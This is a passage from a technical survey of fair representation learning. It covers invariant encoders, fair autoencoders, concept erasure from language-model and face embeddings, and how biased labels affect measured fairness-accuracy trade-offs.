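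If the lists differ, the method chooses a common distribution of codes and couples each group's inputs to it so that the code is as informative as possible about the input. Finding the best coupling is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum. The method tries each group's own distribution as the common one, as well as a distribution that it finds by Bayesian optimisation, a search technique for functions that are slow to evaluate.

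When the lists differ, the paper's claim that no encoder can reach the limit H(X | A) holds only for encoders that always give the same input the same code. Suppose the lender's files contain only race and repayment, with 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 repaying. H(X | A) is then 0.94 bits, and the earlier three-code encoder, which splits group 0's non-repayers at random between two codes, keeps all of it. Using either group's own distribution for the codes allows only two codes and keeps at most 0.70 bits.

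The same idea works whenever X determines A. The encoder pairs each input with a random one from the other group and uses the pair as the code. The pairs have the same distribution in both groups, and a decoder that receives A can use it to select the original input. Full invariance therefore need not cause any reconstruction error if the decoder has A. If X reveals A only partly, reconstruction without error can be impossible. In the earlier case where X has two values and one of them makes A = 1 more likely, an invariant Z retains no information about X.

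The paper tested its functions on synthetic points in three dimensions, with 10,000 samples from each of two groups. LEACE and another linear method preserved most of the information about X but left A easy to predict. Two non-linear methods removed A but also much of X. The perfect erasure functions removed A whether or not the groups' distributions matched, but they reached the limit only when the distributions matched.

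The paper also removed religion from vectors of online comments, which had 3,072 numbers each and came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model. It measured how much information survived by using a neural network to predict the original vectors from the edited ones. The new method leaked far less about religion than existing methods, and the error in predicting the original vectors was similar to that of the other non-linear methods. A model that scored the comments for toxicity also became fairer, with only a small increase in its squared error. Results for removing gender from GloVe word vectors were similar.

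These results depend on estimating the distribution of the vectors, because a real dataset rarely contains the same vector twice. In a sample with two groups of equal size, any one-to-one matching between them counts as perfect erasure, even a random one, but a random matching would give similar comments unrelated codes. The paper attributes a slight loss of utility to errors in its density estimates.

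### Giving the attribute to the decoder

Nobody can compute the best pairing for photographs, so autoencoders have to learn one. Most designs help by giving A to the decoder. The variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues treats X as the product of two independent sources, A and Z. Without its extra penalties, its training loss is

reconstruction loss + KL

The reconstruction loss is the average of −log p(X | Z, A), where p is the probability that the decoder assigns to the true input. The KL term measures how far the encoder's noisy output is from a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal, and limits the total information in Z. The best encoder leaves A out of Z, because the decoder already receives A, so encoding it again would raise the KL term without lowering the reconstruction loss.

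This reasoning leads to a bound on leakage that Moyer and colleagues used in 2018 in place of an adversary:

I(Z; A) ≤ KL + reconstruction loss − H(X | A)

The KL term is at least the total information in Z, and the part of that information that goes beyond A is at least H(X | A) minus the reconstruction loss. The leakage is therefore at most the KL term plus the reconstruction loss, minus H(X | A). Since H(X | A) depends only on the data, lowering the sum of the other two terms lowers the bound. For the eight numbers, H(X | A) is 2 bits. The rank encoder can have a KL term of 2 bits and no reconstruction loss, so the bound is zero. An encoder that copies X needs a KL term of 3 bits, so the bound is 1 bit, which equals its actual leakage.

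A real network never reaches the minimum, so some leakage can remain. Louizos and colleagues point out that leakage also arises when Y and A are correlated, because training Z to predict Y draws information about A into Z. But if Z is trained without Y, it can lose the information needed to predict Y. They therefore train the autoencoder and the classifier together, with the MMD penalty described earlier.

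### Three ways to fail

Reconstructions can fail in three ways, each with a different remedy. The output can be blurred because Z has lost harmless detail. It can move towards an average of the groups because the decoder has no access to A. It can also look perfect because Z still contains A, in which case the decoder doesn't use the copy of A it receives. Among the eight numbers, the input 2 illustrates each failure.

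| Design | Output for 2 | Average squared error | Leakage | Output if A is switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z is the rank, decoder has A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Blur: Z shows only the upper or lower half of the group, decoder has A | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Average group: Z is the rank, decoder lacks A | 4 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Ignored attribute: Z copies X, decoder has A | 2 | 0 | 1 bit | 2 |

Distinguishing the first design from the last requires more than reconstruction error. One test is to switch the value of A at the decoder, because the output changes only if the decoder uses A.

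Even then, the output may not be the right counterpart. If the encoder paired 2 with 7 instead of 6, switching A would turn 2 into 7, and the reconstruction loss does not favour either pairing. In Simai and colleagues' synthetic experiment, this kind of error grew steadily as the attribute overlapped more with one coordinate.

### Censored autoencoders

Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, compared decoders with and without A as an input. They trained variational autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and reduced each image to 20 numbers. A was the digit, so an invariant Z could describe only the handwriting style. Without a penalty on leakage, a classifier recovered the digit from Z far more often than the roughly 10% expected by chance.

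| Parts that receive A | Accuracy in recovering A from Z |
|---|---|
| Neither | 97.1% |
| Decoder only | 84.1% |
| Encoder and decoder | 75.1% |

Giving A to the decoder reduced the leakage, but not nearly as much as the theory of the ideal encoder would suggest.

Wang and colleagues then tried two remedies. One, which they call adversarial censoring, added an adversary with weight λ, and the other multiplied the KL term by γ. As λ or γ increased, the classifier's accuracy approached chance and the estimated mutual information approached zero. They used the evidence lower bound, which is the negative of the autoencoder's loss, to measure how much each remedy degraded its performance.

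When the decoder had A, adversarial censoring reduced this score only slightly, and the images appeared to improve. Raising γ reduced the score more and made the images blurrier, because the KL term limits all information in Z, including harmless details of style. When neither the encoder nor the decoder had A, censoring quickly reduced the score and severely degraded the generated images. These autoencoders also needed much stronger penalties to reach similar invariance. Wang and colleagues show results at λ = 20 and γ = 8 for decoders with A, and at λ = 50 and 100 and γ = 20 and 50 for decoders without it.

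The difference is large even though hiding the digit removes little information. The ten digits are about equally common, so A has an entropy of only 3.3 bits, but these bits determine which pixels are black. A decoder given the style but not the digit has to produce one compromise output for all ten digits, just as the decoder without A output 4 for both 2 and 6.

Teru and Chakraborty (2019), in *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification*, applied adversarial censoring to photographs from UTKFace, a dataset of about 23,000 faces, with race in five categories as A. Their decoder received A, but they note that without an adversary it learns to ignore this input, so switching the race has no effect on the output. They describe a trade-off in setting the weight λ. A high λ restricts what Z contains about the face and lowers reconstruction quality, while a low λ leaves race in Z.

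The adversary's accuracy peaked at 94.3% and had fallen to 61% when training stopped for lack of computing power. A classifier that predicted gender from Z was 84.8% accurate, compared with 89.5% for one that used an ordinary autoencoder. The variance of gender classification accuracy across the races fell from 11.3 to 6.7, but accuracy fell for every race, and mostly fell more for those that had been classified more accurately.

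The 61% figure is hard to interpret. The paper reports that 88% of the training images belong to one racial category, in which case always guessing that category would be more accurate than the adversary. Teru and Chakraborty also acknowledge that the adversary may have removed information other than race, so part of the accuracy loss may be avoidable.

Invariance can even improve prediction of Y when A is a nuisance. Louizos and colleagues used photographs of 38 people under five lighting directions, with lighting as A and identity as Y. Two probes recovered the lighting from the original images with about 95% and 96% accuracy, and from Z with 44% and 57%. Accuracy in identifying the person rose from 78% to 85%. Z cannot contain more information about identity than the photograph, so the gain must come from making identity easier to learn from limited examples. The lighting was only partly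 removed, since the probes' accuracy on Z was still well above the 20% expected by chance if the five directions are equally common.

### Moving the attribute into a second code

Some newer systems have the encoder produce two codes and require only one of them to be invariant to A. The decoder receives both codes instead of the value of A. This can preserve the reconstruction, but it protects A only if nobody shares the second code.

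A diffusion autoencoder represents an image with two codes. A network reduces the image to a semantic code that describes its main features. The decoder starts from the stochastic code, an image of random-looking noise, and removes the noise step by step, guided by the semantic code. In faces, the semantic code normally holds features such as sex, facial structure and skin type, while the stochastic code holds changeable details such as pose and expression.

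Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*, made the semantic code independent of skin type among people of the same sex. They started from a model trained on 70,000 faces and adapted it to 1,270 photographs of people from three African and three European countries. The model moved the features associated with skin type into the stochastic code. Skin type is related to many facial features, so the semantic code lost much of its ability to describe a face, and the generated images became blurred and unrealistic.

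To fix this, Hwa and colleagues constrained only part of the semantic code and trained the rest to predict skin type. The decoder then used the unconstrained part in place of A. The images became clean again, and changing that part altered skin type while leaving other features mostly intact. Because they applied the constraint separately within each sex, the code could still carry differences that depend on both skin type and sex, such as the headwraps often worn by women in sub-Saharan Africa.

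The figures below are for the version that constrained the whole semantic code. Dependence is the squared distance correlation between skin type and the code. This measure is related to distance covariance and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | Balanced accuracy on sex | Dependence on skin type | Average gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion autoencoder | 93.0% | 0.326 | 11.5 points |
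| Constraint on the predicted sex | 94.8% | 0.120 | 9.9 points |
| Constraint on the semantic code | 96.6% | 0.076 | 5.0 points |

The most accurate classifier used a code that reconstructed faces poorly, so accuracy on one task is a bad guide to reconstruction quality. The gain in accuracy may not have come from the constraint, because Hwa and colleagues trained the constrained models to reconstruct faces and predict sex at the same time, but trained the ordinary model's classifier in a separate step.

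### Which features lose accuracy

Total reconstruction error can rise a lot even when the features that matter are reconstructed almost as well as before. Rodríguez-Vítores, Lalanne and Loubes (2025), in *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients*, built a dataset that allows error on those features to be measured separately. It has 30,000 cases with 16 features. Eight core features are noisy copies of a two-dimensional response, and eight spurious features are noisy copies of a binary attribute A. A matches a binary version of the response in 70% of cases.

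They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code and a decoder without A. The loss was

(1 − α) · reconstruction error + α · SW₂²

SW₂², the squared sliced Wasserstein distance, is the average squared W₂ distance between the two groups' codes when they are projected onto each of many random directions. Raising α from 0 to 0.75 brought the two groups' codes closer together. Adding noise during training to protect the privacy of individual records made little difference to this.

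Given how the data were constructed, most of the added reconstruction error should come from the spurious features. The part they share with A has a total variance of 8 · 0.25 = 2, and a decoder that isn't given A cannot reconstruct it from an invariant code. The group means differ by only 0.13 in each core feature, so by the formula w₀ · w₁ · W₂², making the core features independent of A adds a total squared error of only about 0.04.

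Removing A could even improve the reconstruction of the core features. The best linear encoder with two outputs would use one for A, because the spurious features' shared direction has a variance of 2.4, compared with about 0.5 for each of the two core directions. Removing A frees that output for the second core direction. The total error would then rise by nearly 2, but the error on the core features would fall. This only works because A is concentrated in features that nobody needs. In photographs, the features that reveal skin type or gender are also needed to reconstruct the face.

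### Face embeddings

Face recognition systems store a vector for each person, called a template, and compare new photographs with it. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) remove gender or ethnicity from these vectors without retraining the recognition network. They use an autoencoder with two codes. A linear map produces the new template, a second network produces a 32-number code for the attribute, and a decoder rebuilds the original vector from both. After training, the system keeps only the linear map and no longer computes the attribute code.

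The map is trained to make an auxiliary classifier as uncertain as possible about the attribute. Giving everyone the same template would achieve this but make the system useless, so another term in the loss keeps the similarity between two templates of one person close to the similarity of the original vectors. Training starts from the leading principal components, which already distinguish people well.

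Öztürk and colleagues measured leakage with the strongest of four kinds of classifier, tested on people not seen in training. TEMPER recognised 82.4% of genuine pairs at a fixed low false-match rate, with gender leakage of at most 52.5% (chance is 50%). The best earlier method recognised 76.7%. Keeping fewer principal components, which uses no gender labels, recognised at most 5.1% at similar leakage and a false-match rate of one in 1,000. PFRNet, an older autoencoder with two codes, matches the moments of one code across groups. At the same false-match rate of one in 1,000, it recognised fewer than 0.1% of genuine pairs whenever gender leakage was below 92%.

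They also found that noise can hide leakage during training. In one variant, the auxiliary classifier received a noisy version of the template, but the system stored the template without noise. The classifier's accuracy on gender was at most 51.8%, while a new network trained on the stored templates reached at least 62.2%. Variational autoencoders have the same risk, since their encoders produce both an average and a noisy sample. Louizos and colleagues used the sample for predictions because they found the extra noise helped with invariance.

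Öztürk and colleagues argue that removing gender must reduce recognition accuracy. A template that identifies a person with certainty also determines that person's gender, so it cannot be independent of gender. But the unavoidable loss may be small. Among a million people, half of them women, identifying someone takes about 20 bits, and by the same argument as for H(X | A), hiding gender removes only one of them. An ideal encoder could pair each woman with a different man, give both the same template, and still distinguish them from everyone else. Two random people would then share a template about once in a million comparisons. A practical encoder has to pair people it has never seen, using photographs that vary in pose and lighting, so its loss can be much larger.

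## Erasing attributes from language-model embeddings

An embedding is the vector that a pretrained model produces for a word, sentence or document. Concept erasure means learning a map from a language model's embeddings X to edited vectors Z. The map should remove an attribute A, such as gender or dialect, but keep the information that later classifiers need to predict a label Y, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a message. Erasure is supervised if training the map uses labels for both A and Y, and unsupervised if it uses only labels for A.

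Most studies use the same two collections of text. Bias in Bios contains about 400,000 short biographies from the web, with 28 professions as Y and gender as A. About 54% of the people are men, so a probe that always guesses "man" is 54% accurate. DIAL contains tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with the dialect as a stand-in for the author's race. Y is either the tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet mentions another user.

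### What linear erasure leaves behind

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents an early method called iterative null-space projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict A, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than chance. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy in telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

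Neural probes can still recover an attribute after linear erasure because the erasure need only equalise the groups' average vectors. LEACE, which removes a single direction for a binary attribute, is an extreme case. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, applied it to BERT's embeddings of the biographies. A neural probe's accuracy on gender fell only from 99.4% to 98.6%, and accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 79.8%. LEACE barely lowers profession accuracy here because it removes almost nothing that a neural probe uses.

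INLP lowers accuracy more. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings, using 300 linear classifiers, accuracy on profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Much of this loss was probably unnecessary even for protection against linear classifiers, since LEACE lowered accuracy by about two points at most in similar tests. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) likewise found that one well-chosen projection of word vectors gave about as much of this protection as INLP's 35 rounds and changed the similarities between words less.

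A probe can also fail because of how it was trained. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders of tweets against an adversary that predicted the tweet author's race. In one case the adversary was 49.0% accurate, but a new network of the same design, trained on the trained encoder's vectors, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

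### How Obliviator works

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, wanted to measure the cost of hiding an attribute from non-linear probes too. Their method, Obliviator, changes the embeddings gradually over many rounds. If X′ is the input to the current round and X is the original embedding, each round has two steps:

1. Train a small neural encoder to minimise HSIC(Z, A) − τ₁ · HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂ · HSIC(Z, X′) − τ₃ · HSIC(Z, Y), where the weights τ set how strongly to preserve each kind of information. Unsupervised erasure omits the last term.
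2. Find smooth functions of Z that have no covariance with functions of A and as much as possible with functions of X, X′ and, if available, Y. The values of these functions become the next round's X′.

The second step solves an eigenvalue problem, as the kernel encoder of Sadeghi and colleagues does. It makes useful information more prominent, so the next encoder is more likely to keep it. This matters because HSIC adds up many separate patterns of dependence, so an encoder can keep the total high by preserving the strong patterns and dropping the weak ones, even if the weak ones predict Y.

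Akbari and colleagues also tried training a single encoder without the second step. It never fully hid gender, but it could leave the information in a form that was hard for a neural network to learn. With a four-layer encoder, neural probes predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine, a classifier that compares points using a kernel, was about 80% accurate. After the second step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine.

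They therefore tested each method with ten probes (seven support vector machines and three neural networks) and reported the highest accuracy any probe reached. For Obliviator, they measured leakage and task accuracy after every round, which gives a curve that starts at the original embeddings and ends where leakage is roughly at chance.

### The last few points of leakage

On BERT's original embeddings, without task labels, the best earlier methods left gender predictable at 8 points above chance in the biographies, and race at 9 and 12 points above chance in the two tweet tasks. With task labels and BERT fine-tuned on each task, they left the attribute predictable at 12 to 14 points above chance. These methods therefore seemed to lose little task accuracy partly because they had not fully removed the attribute. Obliviator brought prediction of the attribute close to chance in every setting,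 and had higher task accuracy than the earlier methods at each level of leakage.

The last part of the erasure was the slowest. On the biographies, without task labels, lowering gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds of computation, and lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds. Simai and colleagues report that by the time Obliviator had lowered gender accuracy to about 56%, accuracy on profession had fallen from roughly 80% to about 56% without task labels and 61% with them.

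Some leakage apparently remained even after erasure. The shares of men and women assigned to each profession still differed by an average of 1.47 percentage points, down from 2.04. These differences add up to 41 points over 28 professions, so someone who saw only the predicted professions could guess gender with at least 56% accuracy.

### Task labels, fine-tuning and skewed samples

With task labels, Obliviator hid race in the tweets with very little loss of accuracy in predicting sentiment or mentions, but the loss was clearly larger without labels. Whether a tweet mentions someone is a weak signal among many in its embedding, so a method designed to preserve the embedding as a whole can easily lose it. Profession probably accounts for more of the variation among biographies than mentions do among tweets, and labels made less difference there, although they helped more as erasure went on.

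Fine-tuning, or training the language model further on the task before erasure, also reduced the loss of task accuracy. On the biographies, embeddings from a fine-tuned BERT still gave about 85% accuracy on profession when accuracy on gender had fallen to about 60%. On the mention task, fine-tuning preserved accuracy well even when the erasure used no task labels. But fine-tuning uses those labels too, so it is another way of specifying what to keep. A small loss of accuracy on one labelled task does not show that the embeddings remain useful for others.

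Erasure reduced sentiment accuracy much more when the samples were skewed. Akbari and colleagues followed a design by Elazar and Goldberg, keeping both sentiments and both dialects equally common but varying how often each sentiment occurred with each dialect. In the 80/20 split, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English. They applied Obliviator without task labels to embeddings from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis. The table gives accuracy on sentiment.

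| Split | Before erasure | Race accuracy 75% | Race accuracy 65% | Race accuracy 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60/40 | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70/30 | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80/20 | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

The total loss grew from 0.9 points with a balanced sample to 14.6 points with the most skewed one. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to a biased estimate of dependence. The test tweets were probably balanced, because accuracy before erasure did not rise with the skew, as it would have if race had helped predict sentiment in them. If so, most of the loss at 80/20 comes from an unrepresentative training sample. Race and sentiment are correlated in that sample, so removing race also removes much of the information about sentiment.

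In a similar experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, accuracy before erasure did rise, from 76% with a 50/50 split in the training sample to 84% with an 80/20 split. INLP lowered these accuracies to 75% and 67%, respectively. If the test tweets were as skewed as the training sample, the base-rate gap at 80/20 would be 60 points, and no classifier that satisfies demographic parity could be more than 70% accurate. Most of the 17-point loss would then be unavoidable under full invariance.

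### Removing dimensions with LEOPARD

LEOPARD, the method of Saillenfest and Lemberger, uses a much simpler map. It projects the embeddings onto r dimensions, chosen to minimize the MMD between the groups. A smaller r imposes a stronger constraint and removes more information. The better of its two versions first removes linear information with a form of LEACE. Neither version uses task labels.

The results below are for that version on BERT's embeddings of the biographies.

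| Dimensions kept | Neural probe's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (original) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 600 | 86.3% | 76.7% |
| 400 | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 100 | 55.1% | 61.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Cutting the embeddings to 250 dimensions lowered accuracy in predicting gender by 40 points and in predicting profession by 10. Cutting them from 150 dimensions to 50 lowered gender accuracy by less than 2 points but profession accuracy by 11. After some point, more cuts mostly discard information unrelated to gender.

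Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that use neural networks. After erasure with FaRM, gender could be predicted with 58.8% accuracy and profession with 55.6%. For KRaM, the figures were 56.4% and 51.4%. With 150 dimensions, LEOPARD leaked less gender information than either, and its profession accuracy was 10 to 14 points higher. Much of the accuracy the older methods lost was therefore avoidable.

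LEOPARD also did well on word vectors, whose utility does not depend on a particular task. Keeping 125 of the 300 dimensions reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to 51.8%, close to chance. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings of word pairs fell from 0.70 to 0.64, compared with 0.57 for FaRM and 0.58 for KRaM.

On tweets, however, the neural methods did better. With 15 of 300 dimensions, LEOPARD left race accuracy at 57.2% and sentiment accuracy at 70.2%, while FaRM and KRaM both left race accuracy at 53.7% and sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that when embeddings encode an attribute non-linearly, a projection may have to discard a large part of the space to hide it.

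At about the same measured leakage, LEOPARD reaches 65.5% accuracy on profession, compared with the 56% to 61% reported for Obliviator. However, Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD using only neural probes, with at most 20 training iterations, and the stronger set of probes used for Obliviator might detect more leakage.

### Language models and the source of the cost

Akbari and colleagues repeated the biography experiment with three other language models. GPT-2 gave almost the same trade-off as BERT, and a one-billion-parameter LLaMa model gave a better one. With a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and task labels, accuracy on profession fell only mildly as gender accuracy approached chance. They infer that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link" between gender and profession.

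The experiment partly supports this. Every model was given the same biographies and labels, so a real-world link can't explain why the curves differ. But the models differed in more than what they had learned about gender. BERT's and GPT-2's embeddings have 768 dimensions, LLaMa's 2,048 and DeepSeek's 4,096. The BERT embeddings came from a single special token, while the others were averages over all the tokens in a text.

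The erasure method also matters. Simai and colleagues applied the autoencoder from their synthetic experiment to the same four models, without task labels. The autoencoder preserves information by learning to rebuild X from Z and A. Obliviator instead maximises HSIC between Z and X. HSIC depends on the choice of kernel, and maximising it does not necessarily preserve the most information.

The ranges for Obliviator below cover its supervised and unsupervised versions.

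| Language model | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession: Obliviator | Accuracy on profession: autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMa | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

Obliviator's best result is about 9 points higher with DeepSeek than with BERT, but the autoencoder's is only about 2 points higher. So most of the difference that Akbari and colleagues attribute to the language model seems to come from how well Obliviator handles each model's embeddings. Even with DeepSeek, Obliviator loses at least 6 points that a better method can keep.

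Even a better language model could not predict profession perfectly from embeddings that are fully invariant to gender, because some professions have a much higher share of women than others. At around 80% accuracy, though, this limit may cause little additional loss.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) fixed the permitted loss in advance and measured how much leakage remained. Their method trains a neural probe to predict A and moves each embedding in the direction that makes the probe less certain. To disturb other information less, it allows only small moves along directions in which similar unedited embeddings vary. Without these restrictions, the best version, MANCE++, left 6 to 10 points of leakage on average across the paper's language-model tests.

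One comparison of the erasure methods MANCE++ and Obliviator covered 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. When accuracy in predicting profession could fall by at most 5 points, MANCE++ brought accuracy in predicting gender to within half a point of chance for 12 of the models, while Obliviator did so for none. With a limit of 1 point, MANCE++ succeeded for three models and Obliviator for none.

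These results suggest that hiding gender may reduce accuracy by less than 5 points for most models, but the evidence for complete removal is weak. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage with neural probes, the same kind of classifier that the method trains against, and had only 7,200 training examples per test. They also used results on the test data to choose which round of each method to report. They acknowledge that gender may be recoverable even when these probes fail. A support vector machine might still recover it, as one did from the single encoder that Akbari and colleagues trained.

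## When the measured loss is not a real loss

The losses in the earlier experiments mostly measure disagreement with recorded labels when Z must be independent of A. If the labels are biased against one group, a classifier can agree with them less and still make better decisions. Another fairness criterion might also cause a smaller loss than independence does, and independence might have benefits that overall accuracy does not reflect, such as more equal error rates.

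### Biased labels

Suppose the lender's files cover two equally large groups, half of each group truly repaid, and X reveals both race and who repaid. The records are correct for group 1 but omit a random 60% of group 0's repayments. Only 20% of group 0 then appear to have repaid, and a repayer in that group has a 40% chance of a positive label. The classifier that agrees best with the records therefore rejects everyone in group 0 and approves the repayers in group 1. If demographic parity is required, the classifier that agrees best with the records approves the repayers in both groups.

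| Classifier | Error on recorded labels | Error on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best without a constraint | 10% | 25% |
| Best under parity | 15% | 0% |

On the recorded labels, parity costs 5 points of accuracy. On the true labels, it gains 25.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case of biased labels. A widely used algorithm in US health care predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

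Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the argument by scoring the same classifiers on biased and unbiased labels. They used simulated data and COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. For COMPAS, they treated the recorded outcomes as the truth, selected a subsample in which both groups had the same base rate, and added label errors that depended on group membership. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased labels, but they were more accurate on the unbiased labels, by a margin that grew with the amount of label bias.

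This result depends on the equal base rates. When Wick and colleagues used COMPAS without equalising them, enforcing parity reduced accuracy even on the unbiased labels when the label bias was small, and improved it only when the bias was large enough.

They also simulated a biased training sample with too few positive cases from the protected group. Two of the fair classifiers enforced parity on this sample and overcorrected, favouring the protected group in the wider population. A third enforced parity on unlabelled data from the whole population and avoided the problem.

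Few real datasets have both biased and less biased labels. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used one with 856 students, where the biased labels are people's guesses about how the students would do at school and the less biased labels are the students' actual results. They trained ten fairness methods on the guesses, including the representation methods of Zemel and colleagues and of Madras and colleagues. Fairness and accuracy conflicted when they scored the methods against the guesses, but improved together when they used the actual results. The sample is small, and they note that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

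### What the recorded labels cannot settle

It is also possible that the lender's records are correct, and that group 0 applicants whose files look good really repay only 40% of the time. The joint distribution of X, A and the recorded labels is the same whether the records are right or wrong, so collecting more of the same data cannot settle the question. If the records are correct, parity really does raise the error rate from 10% to 15%.

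The lender can still work out how much bias would change the conclusion. If the records miss a share m of group 0's repayments, a group 0 applicant with a good file truly repays with probability 0.4/(1 − m). This exceeds 50% when m is above 20%, and parity then improves true accuracy. The lender would need to audit the records to find out whether they miss that many repayments.

Bias can also affect the inputs. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume correct labels but features that separate positive from negative cases less well in one group. In their example, half of each group is qualified. Qualified people average 4 on an exam in both groups, while unqualified people average 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The most accurate cut-offs are 2.5 for group 0 and 2 for group 1, which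 reject 6.7% and 2.3% of the qualified people. Lowering group 0's cut-off to 2 gives both groups the same true-positive rate, as equal opportunity requires. But more unqualified people in group 0 then pass, which raises its error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%.

Dutta and colleagues prove that there are always "ideal" distributions of the features for which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the example, moving the average of group 0's unqualified people from 1 to 0 makes 2 the best cut-off for both groups. But such distributions exist for every dataset that fits the paper's assumptions, so their existence is not evidence that a particular dataset is biased. The paper acknowledges that these distributions are not unique.

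The loss in this example is real for anyone who has only these scores, but better information can reduce it. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature improves the separation within a group exactly when it adds information about Y beyond what X provides for that group. Suppose a second test, with independent errors of the same size, gives group 0's unqualified people an average of 1 and its qualified people an average of 2. Using both tests reduces the loss that equal opportunity causes in that group from 2.4 to 1.6 points.

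Even when the labels are biased, enforcing parity may not correct them. Favier and colleagues study the case where the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label. If the records miss a share m of a group's positives and wrongly mark a share f of its negatives as positive, then

recorded chance of a positive label = (1 − m) · true chance + f · (1 − true chance)

As long as m + f is below 1, people with a higher true chance also have a higher recorded chance, so ranking each group's members by recorded chance puts them in the right order. A lender who approves the right share of each group then approves the right people. But if the missing repayments all come from one postal district, the ranking can be wrong, and a lender who enforces parity might approve the right number of people from group 0 but the wrong individuals.

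The right constraint also depends on what the world would look like without the bias. Favier and colleagues compare two assumptions. The first, that both groups have the same true base rate, supports parity. The second is that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. Base rates can then differ between groups, in which case enforcing parity would introduce new errors.

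Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, build the first assumption into a representation. They consider a university that wants to admit students by their potential but sees only grades, which may reflect discrimination, and sees them only for the students it admits. They assume that potential has the same distribution in every group and train a variational autoencoder to recover it. On synthetic data, they could check the result against true potential. They point out that in most real settings, researchers can measure utility only against a biased proxy such as grades.

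### Equalized odds instead of independence

A perfect classifier makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds even when differing base rates make it violate demographic parity. Requiring equalized odds instead of demographic parity therefore avoids the accuracy loss caused by the base-rate gap alone. But it lets Z reveal as much about A as Y does, so it can't replace independence if the lender wants to hide race completely.

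Equalized odds can still reduce the accuracy of imperfect predictors. Suppose the lender knows only each applicant's race and a credit score, which is either good or bad. In each group, 65% of repayers have a good score and 65% of non-repayers have a bad one. The groups are equally large, but 30% of applicants in group 0 would repay, compared with 50% in group 1. An applicant with a good score therefore has only a 44% chance of repaying in group 0 and a 65% chance in group 1. The most accurate classifier rejects everyone in group 0 and approves only the applicants with good scores in group 1. This violates equalized odds because it approves 65% of group 1's repayers and none of group 0's.

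| Requirement | Error, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 35% | 32.5% |
| Equalized odds | 35% | 35% | 35.0% |
| Demographic parity | 35% | 36.8% | 35.9% |

The best classifier under equalized odds follows the score in both groups and ignores race. Race helps predict repayment because the base rates differ, but using it this way makes the groups' true-positive rates unequal.

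*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It measures utility as the mutual information I(Ŷ; Y) and the violation of equalized odds as I(Ŷ; A | Y), the information that the prediction carries about A once Y is known. If X and A are independent given Y, and no value of Y rules out a value of A, then the highest utility at zero violation equals that of the best predictor that receives only X.

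The proof gives the predictor a fixed value in place of A. At zero violation, predictions for a given Y have the same distribution in every group. X for a given Y also has the same distribution in every group, so a predictor that treats everyone as a member of group 0 is just as informative.

Under the same assumption, requiring equalized odds does not reduce the utility of an encoder that receives only X. Every such encoder already satisfies equalized odds, because X provides no information about A beyond what Y provides. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025) study these encoders in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*. In their problem, the limits on utility are a cap on compression and a cap ε on how far any value of Z may shift the probabilities of A.

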